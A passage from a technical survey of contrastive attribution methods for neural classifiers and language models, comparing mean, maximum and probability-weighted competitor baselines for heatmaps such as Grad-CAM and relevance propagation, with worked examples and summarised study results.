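and any linear method gives the mean contrast and the raw logit the same map, up to scale. This applies even with two classes. The two weight vectors are then opposites, so z_1 − z_2 is simply 2 z_1.

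Kunin and colleagues measured weights, not heatmaps, so the last step is derived rather than measured. A direct test would measure the gradient of the average logit in the same networks whose heatmaps are compared.

For a network that distinguishes 200 species of bird, Wang and Wang argue instead that positive and negative attributions from the other classes cancel out, and that dividing by 199 shrinks what remains. The conserved sum explains the cancellation, but the division alone can't make the average small, because there are also 199 terms to add up. If the background added 4 points to every species' score, its average contribution would be 4 however many species there were. When the attributions of all the classes sum to zero, the competitors' attributions sum to minus the target's. Their average is then −1/199 of the target's map, and subtracting it makes that map 0.5% stronger without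 changing its pattern.

Piland and colleagues mistakenly claim that the target logit's gradient equals minus the sum of the other logits' gradients. This would also be nearly true in such a network, but only because of its starting weights and training.

Relevance propagation differs because its rule for positive contributions is not linear in the weights. Each map r_k is non-negative and sums to 1, so the competitors' average also sums to 1 and can't be zero everywhere. This may be why subtracting an average changes these maps so much but barely changes Grad-CAM maps.

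### Networks whose average logit is not small

The derivation depends on how the network learned, and it fails in at least three cases.

The first is training with Adam, which divides each weight's step by the square root of its second moment, a running average of its squared gradients. The second moment differs between classes, so steps that would have cancelled under plain gradient descent no longer do. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows this for language models, whose output vectors are the class weights. The second moment was roughly proportional to a token's frequency, so Adam scales down the steps of common tokens more than those of rare ones.

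They trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters on 5 to 20 billion tokens, once with ordinary Adam and once with a version that uses the same averaged second moment for every token's vector. The length of the average vector was 63% to 82% of the vectors' average length with ordinary Adam, and 1% to 3% with the modified version.

These figures help answer whether a large shared shift also affects gradients, which Kim's measurements of the average logit left open. The gradient of the target logit with respect to the final hidden state h is w_t, and that of the centred logit is w_t − w̄. The two differ substantially when w̄ has most of the length of a typical vector. How much of the difference reaches the input depends on the layers below. The drift should be smaller in an image classifier whose classes are equally common, because their second moments would be more alike.

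The second case is a classifier that gives each label its own sigmoid. The gradient on each logit is still p_k − y_k, but the p_k no longer sum to 1. Early in training, when a thousand outputs are all near 0.5, the gradients for an image with one correct label sum to about 499. Gradient descent therefore pushes the average logit down. Subtracting this average would change the attributions, although there is little need for a contrast with such a classifier.

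The third case is deliberate manipulation. The mean contrast completely removes the corner signal that Lerma and Lucas added to every logit of VGG19. Piland and colleagues tested a different attack, fine-tuning four ImageNet networks for one epoch with an extra penalty that drew the heatmaps towards the edges of the picture while preserving accuracy. This penalty is not a function of the probabilities, so its gradients need not sum to zero across classes, and it can create a shared shift. The table gives the mean squared difference between the heatmaps before and after fine-tuning, on 5,000 images.

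| Network | Grad-CAM | Mean contrast |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.102 | 0.046 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.232 | 0.057 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.255 | 0.040 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.111 | 0.115 |

In three networks, the mean contrast reduced the change by more than half, which suggests that much of the manipulation was common to all classes. It gave no protection in ConvNeXt. Fine-tuning may also have changed which regions the networks used, in which case a faithful heatmap should change too. An attacker who knew about the mean contrast could train against it, because a penalty can also act on differences between logits.

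### The variance argument

Piland and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer the mean when there are many classes. They treat the competitors' logits as independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The variance of their mean is then σ²/(K − 1), which is close to zero for a thousand classes. The expected maximum exceeds the distribution's mean by roughly σ√(2 log(K − 1)), which grows with the number of classes. They conclude that the mean gives the contrast score the lowest variance when the logits are widely spread, and that baselines dominated by the largest logit produce noisy heatmaps. They also show that the mean and the log-sum-exp nearly coincide when the logits are tightly clustered.

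The expected maximum grows with the number of logits, but that doesn't mean its variance is large. For 999 independent draws from a normal distribution with variance σ², the maximum has a variance of only about 0.12σ². That is still more than the mean's 0.001σ², but the contrast score also includes the target logit. If the target logit is independent of the others and also has variance σ², the score's variance is about 1.12σ² with the maximum and 1.00σ² with the mean, a difference of 12%.

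Real logits are not independent draws. Beagles and foxhounds share features, so their logits tend to rise together. If every pair of competitors has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/(K − 1)]

which approaches ρσ² instead of zero as classes are added. The assumption also conflicts with the conserved sum. In a network whose logits average zero, the competitors' mean is exactly −z_t/(K − 1), so it can't be independent of the target logit.

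More fundamentally, low variance is the wrong goal. By that standard the best baseline is a constant such as zero, which has no variance, but subtracting zero leaves the raw logit. Much of the variation in a good baseline comes from real differences between pictures, and removing it would discard information about the competing classes. The variance of the score across pictures also doesn't measure the noise in one picture's heatmap, which depends on the gradients.

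Suppose each class's gradient contains independent noise with variance τ². Subtracting the mean of the other logits then gives a noise variance of τ²[1 + 1/(K − 1)], while subtracting a single competitor gives 2τ². Under these assumptions, the mean produces a less noisy heatmap than a single competitor, but the raw logit has the least noise, with variance τ². With a thousand classes, the mean improves on a single competitor largely because it subtracts so little of any one class's gradient.

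## Subtracting the strongest competitor or a chosen alternative

With a thousand classes, the mean contrast gives the closest competitor hardly any weight. The max contrast instead subtracts only the highest competing logit. A user can also choose the competing class, or foil, such as the class a doctor suspected before seeing the classifier's answer.

### Facts and foils

The idea of a foil comes from the philosophy of explanation, where the fact is what happened and the foil is the alternative it is compared with. In *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), the philosopher Peter Lipton starts from the view that explaining an event means giving its causes. But every event has many causes, and which of them explains it depends on the question. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine happened this year rather than in other years,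 while a failure to store food may explain why it happened in India rather than in other countries.

Lipton proposes that a good answer to "Why P rather than Q?" names a cause of P (the fact) that has no counterpart in the case of Q (the foil). If a runner took steroids, that explains why he beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat one who took them too. Likewise, a feature that adds the same amount to two logits doesn't explain why one is higher than the other.

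He rejects the simpler idea that we can explain the fact alone and then point out that it ruled out the foil. If that were enough, one explanation would work against every foil. A raw logit's attribution has this limitation, because it stays the same whichever class is the alternative.

Naming a foil also makes a vague question answerable. An event could have failed to happen in many ways, so it's often unclear what would have been different without it. Lipton imagines a car belching black smoke. Many causes of the smoke are also things the engine needs to run, so the owner does better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally.

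This argument supports using a foil, but not necessarily the runner-up. In Lipton's examples, the foil depends on the asker's interests. A doctor may want to compare a diagnosis with a dangerous disease that the classifier ranked fifth.

### The nearest boundary

The case for the runner-up comes from geometry. The max contrast is

X_t = z_t − max_(j≠t) z_j = min_(j≠t) (z_t − z_j)

The logit of t minus the largest other logit is positive when the network predicts t, negative when it predicts another class, and zero where the prediction changes. The mean contrast lacks this property. In the four-class example, B has a mean contrast of 1.33 although the network predicts A. The log-odds lack it too, since they are zero at a probability of one half and the network can predict a class whose probability is lower than that.

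A's highest competitor is B, so A's max contrast has the attributions (0, 2, −1). The body contributes nothing to A's lead over B, the head adds 2, and the background subtracts 1.

In a linear model, the distance from the input to the boundary between t and j is the difference between their logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors:

d_j = (z_t − z_j) / ‖w_t − w_j‖

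| Competitor | A's attributions minus the competitor's | Difference in logits | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | (0, 2, −1) | 1 | 0.45 |
| C | (3, −1, 0) | 2 | 0.63 |
| D | (3, 3, −1) | 5 | 1.15 |

The runner-up always has the smallest difference in logits, and here it also has the nearest boundary. This is usual when the weight differences have similar lengths, but not guaranteed. A competitor 2 points behind A, with a weight difference of length 10, would have a boundary only 0.2 away. In a deep network the boundaries curve, so the formula is only an approximation near the input.

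Removing a feature can also move the input across a boundary other than the nearest one. Fading out the body leaves A's lead over B unchanged, but C overtakes A once less than a third of the body is left. The max contrast therefore gives the body no attribution, even though removing it changes the prediction.

### What one competitor leaves out

The table gives the max contrast for each class in the example.

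| Class | Competitor subtracted | Body | Head | Background | Max contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | A | −3 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| D | A | −3 | −3 | 1 | −5 |

The rows for A and B are exact negatives of each other, because each class is the other's highest competitor. Wang and Wang show the same relationship for the two most probable species in bird photographs and consider it a drawback of the max contrast. The relationship seems harmless in itself, since anything that raises A relative to B must lower B relative to A.

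Losing the third class matters more. In A's row the head gets 2 points, yet it adds more to C than to A. Wang and Wang found a similar case in a picture their network gave probabilities of 0.484 for groove-billed ani, 0.251 for fish crow and 0.182 for shiny cowbird. The weighted contrast showed that the bird's head contributed more to the cowbird than to the ani. The max contrast did not show this because it compared the ani only with the crow. The weighted contrast also did better in their perturbation tests.

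The choice of competitor can also be unstable. In another of their pictures, the second and third species had probabilities of 0.202 and 0.195, so their logits differed by only 0.035. A barely visible change to the picture could swap them. The next table shows the effect of such a swap in the four-class example when the head feature increases slightly and the other two stay at 1.

| Value of the head feature | Highest competitor | Body | Head | Background | Max contrast |
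|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | B | 0 | 2.6 | −1 | 1.6 |
| 1.4 | C | 3 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.6 |

The two inputs are almost the same and have the same max contrast, but their attributions are very different. The body goes from irrelevant to decisive, and the head from evidence for A to evidence against it. The max contrast changes continuously with the input, but its gradient jumps where two competitors tie.

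### Fixing the foil or recomputing it

When a method evaluates the network at many inputs, the foil in the max contrast can either stay fixed as the runner-up on the original input or be updated to the highest competitor at each input.

In the four-class example, the Shapley values with B fixed as the foil are (0, 2, −1), as before. If we recompute the highest competitor for every subset of features, they become (1.17, 0.67, −0.83). Both sets add up to 1, but the body ranks first in the second set. Without the body, C beats A, and only the recomputed values take this into account.

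The two versions can differ in the same way under integrated gradients. If the reference input has no features, all the logits grow in proportion along the path, so B stays the highest competitor and the two versions agree. But if the reference shows only the head, C is the highest competitor for the first three quarters of the path and B for the last quarter. Recomputing the highest competitor along the path gives the body 2.25 and the background −0.25, while fixing B gives them 0 and −1. The totals also differ, at 2 and −1, because at the reference A is one point behind C but two points ahead of B.

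A fixed foil is useful for explaining why the network chose A rather than B. It keeps the contrast linear, so the attributions still split into a part for each class, and it makes maps of similar inputs comparable. Recomputing the foil is better for explaining what keeps A in first place. Because the two methods can give such different results, a published heatmap should be labeled with the foil and whether it was fixed.

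### Choosing the foil for an image

Contrast-CAM, introduced in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020), lets the user choose any class as the foil. It follows Grad-CAM but back-propagates a loss instead of a logit. If the network predicts P and the user asks about Q, the loss is the cross-entropy with Q as the correct label. For a photograph of a spoonbill, Grad-CAM highlighted the bird's body, while Contrast-CAM with flamingo as the foil highlighted the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in a flamingo.

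This is close to the difference between two logits, but not identical. The gradient of the loss −log p_Q is

Σ_k p_k ∇z_k − ∇z_Q

where the sum runs over all classes. If the network is certain of P, the sum reduces to ∇z_P and the result is the gradient of z_P − z_Q. Otherwise the remaining classes also contribute. For A against B in the four-class example, the loss gives (−0.28, 1.59, −0.75) instead of (0, 2, −1). The body counts slightly against A because C has some probability and the body separates B from C.

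The formula also applies when P and Q are the same class. The map then shows what keeps the network from being more confident. In a picture of a bull mastiff and a cat, the map highlighted the cat.

For the same picture, Prabhushankar and colleagues computed maps for all 999 possible foils and found that most were the same. The map highlighted the dog's face whether the foil was a golf ball or a minibus. Only similar classes highlighted a more specific region, such as the snout when the foil was a boxer. Some of this agreement is expected because the first term of the gradient doesn't depend on the foil. So a dissimilar foil adds little to an ordinary heatmap, and the choice matters most among classes the network could plausibly confuse. However, the evidence is a handful of pictures, and the paper doesn't test whether the highlighted regions drive the predictions.

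Visser and colleagues ran such a test for their concept-based contrast. They used a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet and took the ten concepts for each target class from its penultimate layer. When they compared beagle with English foxhound, one concept that mattered little for beagles in general strongly favoured the foxhound. Another was important for beagles in general but much less so for this pair.

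To check the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the two highest-ranked concepts from the activations and measured the change in the difference between the two logits. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the top concepts from the contrastive ranking changed this difference more than removing those from a random ranking or from a ranking by importance for the target class alone. The advantage over the target-only ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil. This is the expected benefit of a contrast, since ranking concepts by their importance for beagles alone does not single out the evidence for foxhounds. Visser and colleagues advise against relying on the exact scores, because ten concepts reproduce the activations only approximately. The concepts also came from the target class, so they may miss features that only the foil has.

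Visser and colleagues also tested how specific the concepts were to the chosen pair. For 12 target classes, they removed the top two concepts and compared the effect on the pair with the effect on a broader distinction, such as dogs against everything else. For beagle against foxhound, the removal also affected the evidence for dogs in general. The effect was more specific to the pair when the foil was less similar to the target. Contrasting two similar classes therefore didn't fully isolate what distinguishes them, at least with only ten concepts.

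### Contrasting one word with another

This line of work covered text classifiers before language models. In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked which alternative label a given part of a text is useful against. Language models have far more alternatives, and in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) argue that a single attribution mixes up the many decisions behind each word, such as its part of speech, number and meaning.

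Their example is the input "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attributions usually give most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows but not which one. Attributions against a foil highlight "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when it is "walking".

Yin and Neubig adapt three methods. Written for logits, with t as the predicted token, f as the foil and x_i as the vector that represents input token i, the scores are:

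- **Gradient norm:** the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ∇(z_t − z_f), with the gradient taken with respect to x_i.
- **Gradient times input:** the dot product of that gradient with x_i.
- **Erasure:** the fall in z_t − z_f when zeros replace x_i.

Yin and Neubig tested the methods on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". For 12 sets of pairs, they wrote rules that find the decisive word, then checked how highly each method ranked it. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the decisive word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

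| Method | GPT-2, no foil | GPT-2, with foil | GPT-Neo, no foil | GPT-Neo, with foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The foil helped in all six comparisons, but random scores already reached 0.58 and 0.59, so most of the gains are small. They tended to be larger when the decisive word was further from the prediction. There was no clear gain when GPT-2 gave the ungrammatical word a higher probability than the grammatical one. This isn't necessarily a failure of the method, because the test measures agreement with English grammar, and a model that gets the grammar wrong may not have used the decisive word at all.

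Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. The students made 4,000 predictions, half of them for cases where the model was wrong.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | – |
| Gradient times input, no foil | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, with foil | 65.6% | 63.9% |
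| Erasure, no foil | 63.1% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with both methods, a gain that Yin and Neubig report as statistically significant. For erasure, it made the explanations seem much more useful than this small gain would suggest. The task suited contrastive explanations because the students had to choose between the same two words that the explanation compared.

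A last experiment used 10,000 foils for each of 80 common target words and grouped foils with similar explanations. Many groups made linguistic sense; for example, with "he" as the target, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group. A single foil can therefore often represent the others in its group, much as most of the 999 foils gave the same map for the bull mastiff.

### Finding a foil in a large vocabulary

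Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, study mistakes that language models made on four ordinary benchmarks. Unlike Yin and Neubig, they had no ready-made pairs of words, so they had to find the foils themselves. They explain the logit of a wrong token minus the logit of a token that would have led to a correct answer. They attribute this difference with AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Input tokens with positive relevance favour the mistake, and those with negative relevance favour the correction.

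They chose each pair of tokens as follows:

1. Four language models each marked the first token at which the output went wrong. Human annotators checked the cases in which at least two of them agreed.
2. Among the ten tokens that the failing model ranked highest at that position, the researchers looked for the highest-ranked one that put the answer back on track.
3. If there was none, they searched the top ten of a stronger model, and after that they chose a token by hand.
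4. They kept the pair only if the wrong token's logit was more than 1 higher than the foil's.

The threshold excludes differences that rounding might cause, since running a model at lower numerical precision can change the difference by about 0.5. It also ensures that the model assigned the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the foil.

The main text requires the foil to restore a correct answer, but an appendix more loosely describes the foil as a token that would plausibly lead to a better continuation. Most failures didn't yield a usable pair.

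| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | Excluded for lack of a foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Programming | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

The usable share for IFEval implies about 55 cases, but an appendix puts the full set at 21, so some findings may rest on fewer cases than the table suggests.

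In most of the usable cases from IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, Tan and colleagues could see a likely reason for the mistake in the input token attributions. In MATH, they could not explain many of the mistakes even after tracing relevance through the layers. The most common pattern was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. In one case, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had to write a travel plan without commas but put a comma where "and" would have worked. The instruction about commas should have had negative relevance, as it did in a model with 4 billion parameters, but in the small model it did not.

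These categories depend on human judgement. Two annotators at first agreed in only 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark, on whether the attributions explained a mistake. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88% of the EvalPlus cases.

The attributions from the same contrast also shifted as models improved. On the small model's IFEval failures, larger models usually preferred the correct token, and the instructions had clearly negative relevance. Where a larger model still failed, the attributions hardly changed. Tan and colleagues saw a similar shift as another model was trained, mostly early in fine-tuning.

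In a separate test on 60 failures, masking the highest-ranked input tokens stopped the model from choosing the wrong token after an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 3.7 with ordinary gradients. This supports AttnLRP as an attribution method, but the test didn't compare attributions with and without a foil.

The usable shares show how hard it is to choose a foil for a language model. When an image classifier makes a mistake, the correct label is an obvious foil, but a language model's next token has no such label because many continuations could be correct. The max contrast would always supply a foil, but the runner-up might be a synonym of the wrong token or the start of another wrong answer. Some failures may have no suitable foil because they build up over several steps and changing one token doesn't repair them. For these, Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning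 steps. Their usable cases are the failures that one token could fix, so the patterns they found may not hold for the rest.

They also tested whether the exact foil matters. For each of 12 failures, they tried three other foils and compared the ten input tokens with the highest positive relevance. On average, 7.51 of the ten matched those from the original foil. This suggests that a looser rule could make more failures usable without changing the explanations much.

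But the test covers only the part of the explanation least likely to change with the foil. The attribution of the difference is the wrong token's attribution minus the foil's, and the wrong token's part is the same for every foil. The highest positive scores largely reflect that part. Negative scores depend more on the foil, and Tan and colleagues don't report how closely those agreed across foils, even though the missing negative relevance of "commas" explained the mistake in the travel plan.

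## Weighting the competitors by their probability

The mean contrast counts every competitor equally, and the max contrast counts only one. A third option weights each competitor by its probability. These weights come from differentiating the target's probability, so we don't have to choose them ourselves.

### The gradient of a probability

The log-probability of the target is its logit minus the log-normaliser:

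log p_t = z_t − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the log-normaliser with respect to z_j is p_j, so the chain rule gives

∇log p_t = ∇z_t − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

This sum runs over all classes. Taking the target's own term out of it leaves (1 − p_t) ∇z_t − Σ_(s≠t) p_s ∇z_s, and dividing by 1 − p_t turns the competitors' probabilities into shares:

∇log p_t = (1 − p_t) [∇z_t − Σ_(s≠t) α_s ∇z_s], where α_s = p_s / (1 − p_t)

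The shares α_s add up to 1. Each share equals exp(z_s) divided by the sum of the exponentials of the competitors' logits, so it doesn't depend on the target's logit.

The other two gradients follow from this one. Since ∇p_t = p_t ∇log p_t, the gradient of the probability is the same bracket multiplied by p_t(1 − p_t). The derivative of log(p / (1 − p)) with respect to p is 1 / [p(1 − p)], which cancels that factor, so the gradient of the log-odds is the bracket itself.

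In the four-class example, the competitors' shares are 0.721 for B, 0.265 for C and 0.013 for D.

| Score | Factor | Value | Body | Head | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p_t(1 − p_t) | 0.224 | 0.19 | 0.27 | −0.16 |
| Log-probability | 1 − p_t | 0.338 | 0.28 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 1.22 | −0.73 |

At a single input, each score's factor is the same for every feature, so all three scores give the same map up to scale, as would any other smooth, increasing function of p_t. The scale matters mainly when the network is nearly certain, because the first two factors then approach zero.

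The head now ranks first because it puts A ahead of B, which holds 72% of the competitors' probability. The body also gets some credit for separating A from C, which it did not get in the max contrast.

Lerma and Lucas derive the same gradient and point out that the gradient of p_t alone captures a feature's whole effect on the loss −log p_t, whereas with logits one would need the gradients of all K classes. Contrast-CAM back-propagates a loss of this form with the foil as the target, so its gradient is the bracket for the foil with the sign reversed.

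### Weighted contrast

Wang and Wang reached the same expression from the other direction. They started with attributions of the separate logits and looked for a compromise between the mean and the maximum. For any attribution method φ, they define the weighted contrast as

φ(z_t) − Σ_(s≠t) α_s φ(z_s)

Wang and Wang's first proposition concerns two classes, where a network can have either one output followed by a sigmoid or two outputs followed by a softmax. They state that gradient descent on the same data makes the difference w_1 − w_2 between the two softmax weight vectors equivalent to the sigmoid's single weight vector. Each step moves w_1 and w_2 by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their difference moves twice as far as the single vector would. The two networks follow the same path if the sigmoid network has double the learning rate. An attribution of z_1 − z_2 therefore has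 a counterpart in the one-output network, but an attribution of z_1 alone does not.

The second proposition is the gradient identity, which means that for gradient methods, explaining the weighted contrast of the logits is equivalent to explaining the probability. Wang and Wang extend it to gradient times input and to Grad-CAM without its final ReLU. The extension to Grad-CAM holds because the weight of each feature map is an average of gradients, and averaging preserves the weighted contrast.

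This reduces the computation needed. Calculating the weighted contrast directly for a thousand classes would take a thousand attributions, but explaining p_t takes one backward pass. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, say they missed this on first reading because the original paper presents weighted contrast as a new method. They note that back-propagating from the probability was already common, and see the original paper's value in showing what that computes. They also extend the proof to XGradCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each gradient by the activation at the same position before summing. Those weights don't depend on the class, so the bracket appears there too.

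Users may not know which score they are explaining. Wang and Wang observe that PyTorch classifiers usually end at the logits and leave the softmax to the loss function. Attribution tools such as Captum then explain the logit by default, even with methods designed for probabilities. Adding a softmax layer to the model before running the tool turns a raw-logit map into a weighted contrast.

### An average over foils

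Cai writes the same result as a sum over pairs of classes. Let E_k be the Grad-CAM map of class k's logit before the ReLU. Cai's Theorem 3 states that the map of the target's probability is

p_t Σ_(s≠t) p_s (E_t − E_s)

An intermediate line of the proof reverses the sign of the difference, but the final formula is correct. The formula holds for any method whose map is linear in the gradients, including HiResCAM.

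Each term E_t − E_s maps the contrast with a single foil. Dividing the formula by p_t(1 − p_t) gives Σ α_s (E_t − E_s), so a weighted contrast is an average of the K − 1 foil contrasts, weighted by each foil's share α_s. The example shows how much each foil contrast adds.

| Foil | Share | Contrast with A | Share × contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.721 | (0, 2, −1) | (0, 1.44, −0.72) |
| C | 0.265 | (3, −1, 0) | (0.80, −0.27, 0) |
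| D | 0.013 | (3, 3, −1) | (0.04, 0.04, −0.01) |

The last column sums to (0.84, 1.22, −0.73), up to rounding. Almost all of the body's credit comes from C, and C also lowers the head's credit because the head supports C more than A. The max contrast does not capture either effect.

Cai uses the theorem to explain why a probability map can leave out a second object that the logit map highlights. If E_t highlights a dog as well as the target cat, subtracting the dog's map removes the dog, but only to the extent that the dog's class has a large share of the weight. An object whose class gets almost no probability stays in the map if it raises the target's logit.

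### Log-odds and the entropy of the shares

The log-odds of class t equal z_t − log Σ_(s≠t) exp(z_s). Differentiating the log-sum-exp baseline weights each competitor's gradient by its softmax probability among the competitors. The log-sum-exp map of Piland and colleagues is therefore identical to Wang and Wang's weighted Grad-CAM before the final ReLU.

The attributions don't add up to the log-odds, however. In the example they sum to 1.32, but the log-odds of a probability of 0.662 are 0.67. To see where the difference comes from, take the logarithm of a share:

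log α_s = z_s − log Σ_(k≠t) exp(z_k)

Multiplying by α_s, summing over the competitors and rearranging gives

log Σ_(s≠t) exp(z_s) = Σ_(s≠t) α_s z_s + H, where H = −Σ_(s≠t) α_s log α_s

H is the entropy of the shares, which measures how evenly the competitors divide their probability. It is 0 if one competitor has all of it and log(K − 1) if they all have the same amount. The log-odds equal the target logit minus the weighted average of the others, minus H. For shares of 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013, H is 0.64, which is the gap between the weighted-baseline score and the log-odds.

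The entropy H reflects the number of competitors. The target competes with all of them together, and several with similar logits hold more probability than any one of them. If 999 competitors each had a logit 5 points below the target's, the weighted average would also be 5 points below it and H would be 6.9. The log-odds would then be −1.9, but the attributions in a linear model like the example's would add up to 5, so their sum doesn't measure confidence.

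Entropy also explains why the weights must be held constant when differentiating the score z_t − Σ α_s z_s. The weights depend on the input, so differentiating them too no longer gives the weighted contrast. In the example, the result would be (0.15, 1.71, −0.92), which attributes almost nothing to the body. The log-sum-exp avoids this error because the change in H exactly cancels the effect of the changing weights.

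### Between the mean and the maximum

The log-sum-exp belongs to a family of baselines with one adjustable number, L:

B_L = (1/L) log [ Σ_(s≠t) exp(L z_s) / (K − 1) ]

As L approaches 0, B_L approaches the mean of the competitors' logits. At L = 1, it equals their log-sum-exp minus log(K − 1), and as L grows, it approaches their maximum. Piland and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that B_1 always lies between the mean and the maximum. In the example, the mean is 2.33, B_1 is 3.23 and the maximum is 4.

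The gradient of B_L is a weighted average of the competitors' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(L z_s). The table shows how the attributions change with L.

| L | Share of B | Share of C | Share of D | Body | Head | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | 1.28 | 1.03 | −0.65 |
| 1 (log-odds) | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.84 | 1.22 | −0.73 |
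| 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.000 | 0.36 | 1.64 | −0.88 |
| ∞ (maximum) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The body and the head change places at L = log 2, or about 0.69, where B's weight is exactly twice C's.

L sets how much more a likely competitor counts than an unlikely one. If one competitor is ten times as probable as another, it gets ten times the weight at L = 1, about three times at L = 0.5 and a hundred times at L = 2. Only L = 1 matches the gradient of the model's own probability, so it suits analyses of what would change that probability. A larger L suits analyses focused on the most probable competitors, and the weighted baseline it gives changes more smoothly than the maximum when two competitors are almost tied.

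With many classes, L = 1 can give the runner-up less than half the weight. Suppose 998 classes each have a logit 6 points below the runner-up's. Each is about 400 times less likely than the runner-up, but together they hold 71% of the competitors' probability, so the runner-up's share is 29%. At L = 2 it would be over 99%.

When the competitors' logits are close together, Piland and colleagues treat the mean and the log-sum-exp as interchangeable, because the two differ by only about half the variance of those logits. But a heatmap depends on the baselines' gradients, which can differ more than their values. If the logits have a small spread σ, the values differ by order σ², while the weights that the log-sum-exp gradient gives the competitors differ from equal weights by a relative amount of order σ. With σ = 0.1, the values differ by about 0.005, but a typical weight is about 10% above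 or below an equal weight.

The weights also depend on how well calibrated the network is. In a calibrated classifier, about 70% of the predictions made with a probability of 0.7 are correct. Many networks are overconfident, and a common remedy is to divide all logits by a temperature T greater than 1, which lowers the top probability without changing the order of the classes. The gradient of the new log-odds is

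(1/T) [∇z_t − Σ_(s≠t) α'_s ∇z_s], with α'_s proportional to exp(z_s / T)

Dividing the logits by T therefore has the same effect on the map as changing L from 1 to 1/T. With T = 2, A's probability in the example falls from 0.662 to 0.486, and the body ranks first instead of the head. The network still predicts A for the same inputs. The maps from the mean and max contrasts change only in scale.

This dependence is reasonable if we want to explain the probabilities, since the recalibrated model does give C and D a larger share. It is less welcome if we only want to explain why A came first. We also usually adjust T to make the probabilities more accurate overall, which doesn't guarantee correct shares among the competitors for a particular input.

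### Softmax-gradient relevance propagation

Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida brought these weights into relevance propagation in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), three years before Wang and Wang's paper. They wanted to improve on the contrastive version by Gu and colleagues, which penalises all competitors equally. They use a small made-up network to show that two equal penalties can cancel the relevance of the neuron that matters most for the target, so that the credit goes to the wrong input.

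Their method starts the backward pass with the derivatives of the target's probability:

- the target class starts with p_t(1 − p_t);
- each competitor s starts with −p_t p_s.

These amounts sum to zero, as in the method of Gu and colleagues, but a likely competitor now gets a larger penalty than an unlikely one. The method then propagates them back with the usual rules and sets negative pixels to zero. In a picture of a spider on its web, the map for "spider web" left out almost all of the spider. Iwana and colleagues also thought the contrast with equal penalties had more trouble with birds, because ImageNet has about 60 bird classes. Both methods did badly when the target was a minor part of the picture, such as chocolate sauce on a dessert. They attributed this to the competitors' relevance overwhelming the target's.

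The result is not an attribution of the probability. Let r_k again be the map that results when class k starts with a score of 1. The method computes

p_t(1 − p_t) [r_t − Σ_(s≠t) α_s r_s]

which has the right weights, but each r_k contains only proportions. To match gradient times input in a linear model without constant terms, each class would have to start with its derivative multiplied by its logit. Wang and Wang call the use of the softmax gradient as a starting relevance insufficiently justified, and the missing logits are one reason to agree.

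In the four-class example, the rule for positive contributions gives A the proportions (0.60, 0.40, 0), and the competitors' weighted average is (0.54, 0.27, 0.19). The difference is (0.06, 0.13, −0.19). The head scores highest, as in the weighted contrast, whereas equal penalties put the body far ahead. But the head's score is 2.3 times the body's, compared with 1.5 times in the weighted contrast. Adding 4 background points to every class lowers the ratio to 1.7, so the map still changes under a shift that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

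### Where the equivalence stops

With some methods, the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds give the same map up to scale, but that map does not equal the target's map minus the weighted maps of the competitors.

Taking absolute values of the gradient is an example. Multiplying a gradient by a positive factor multiplies its absolute values by the same factor, so the three scores still agree. But the absolute value of a difference isn't the difference of the absolute values. Eriksson and colleagues removed this step from FullGrad to obtain a weighted contrast. The resulting maps were negative everywhere and showed a contrast between regions only after rescaling.

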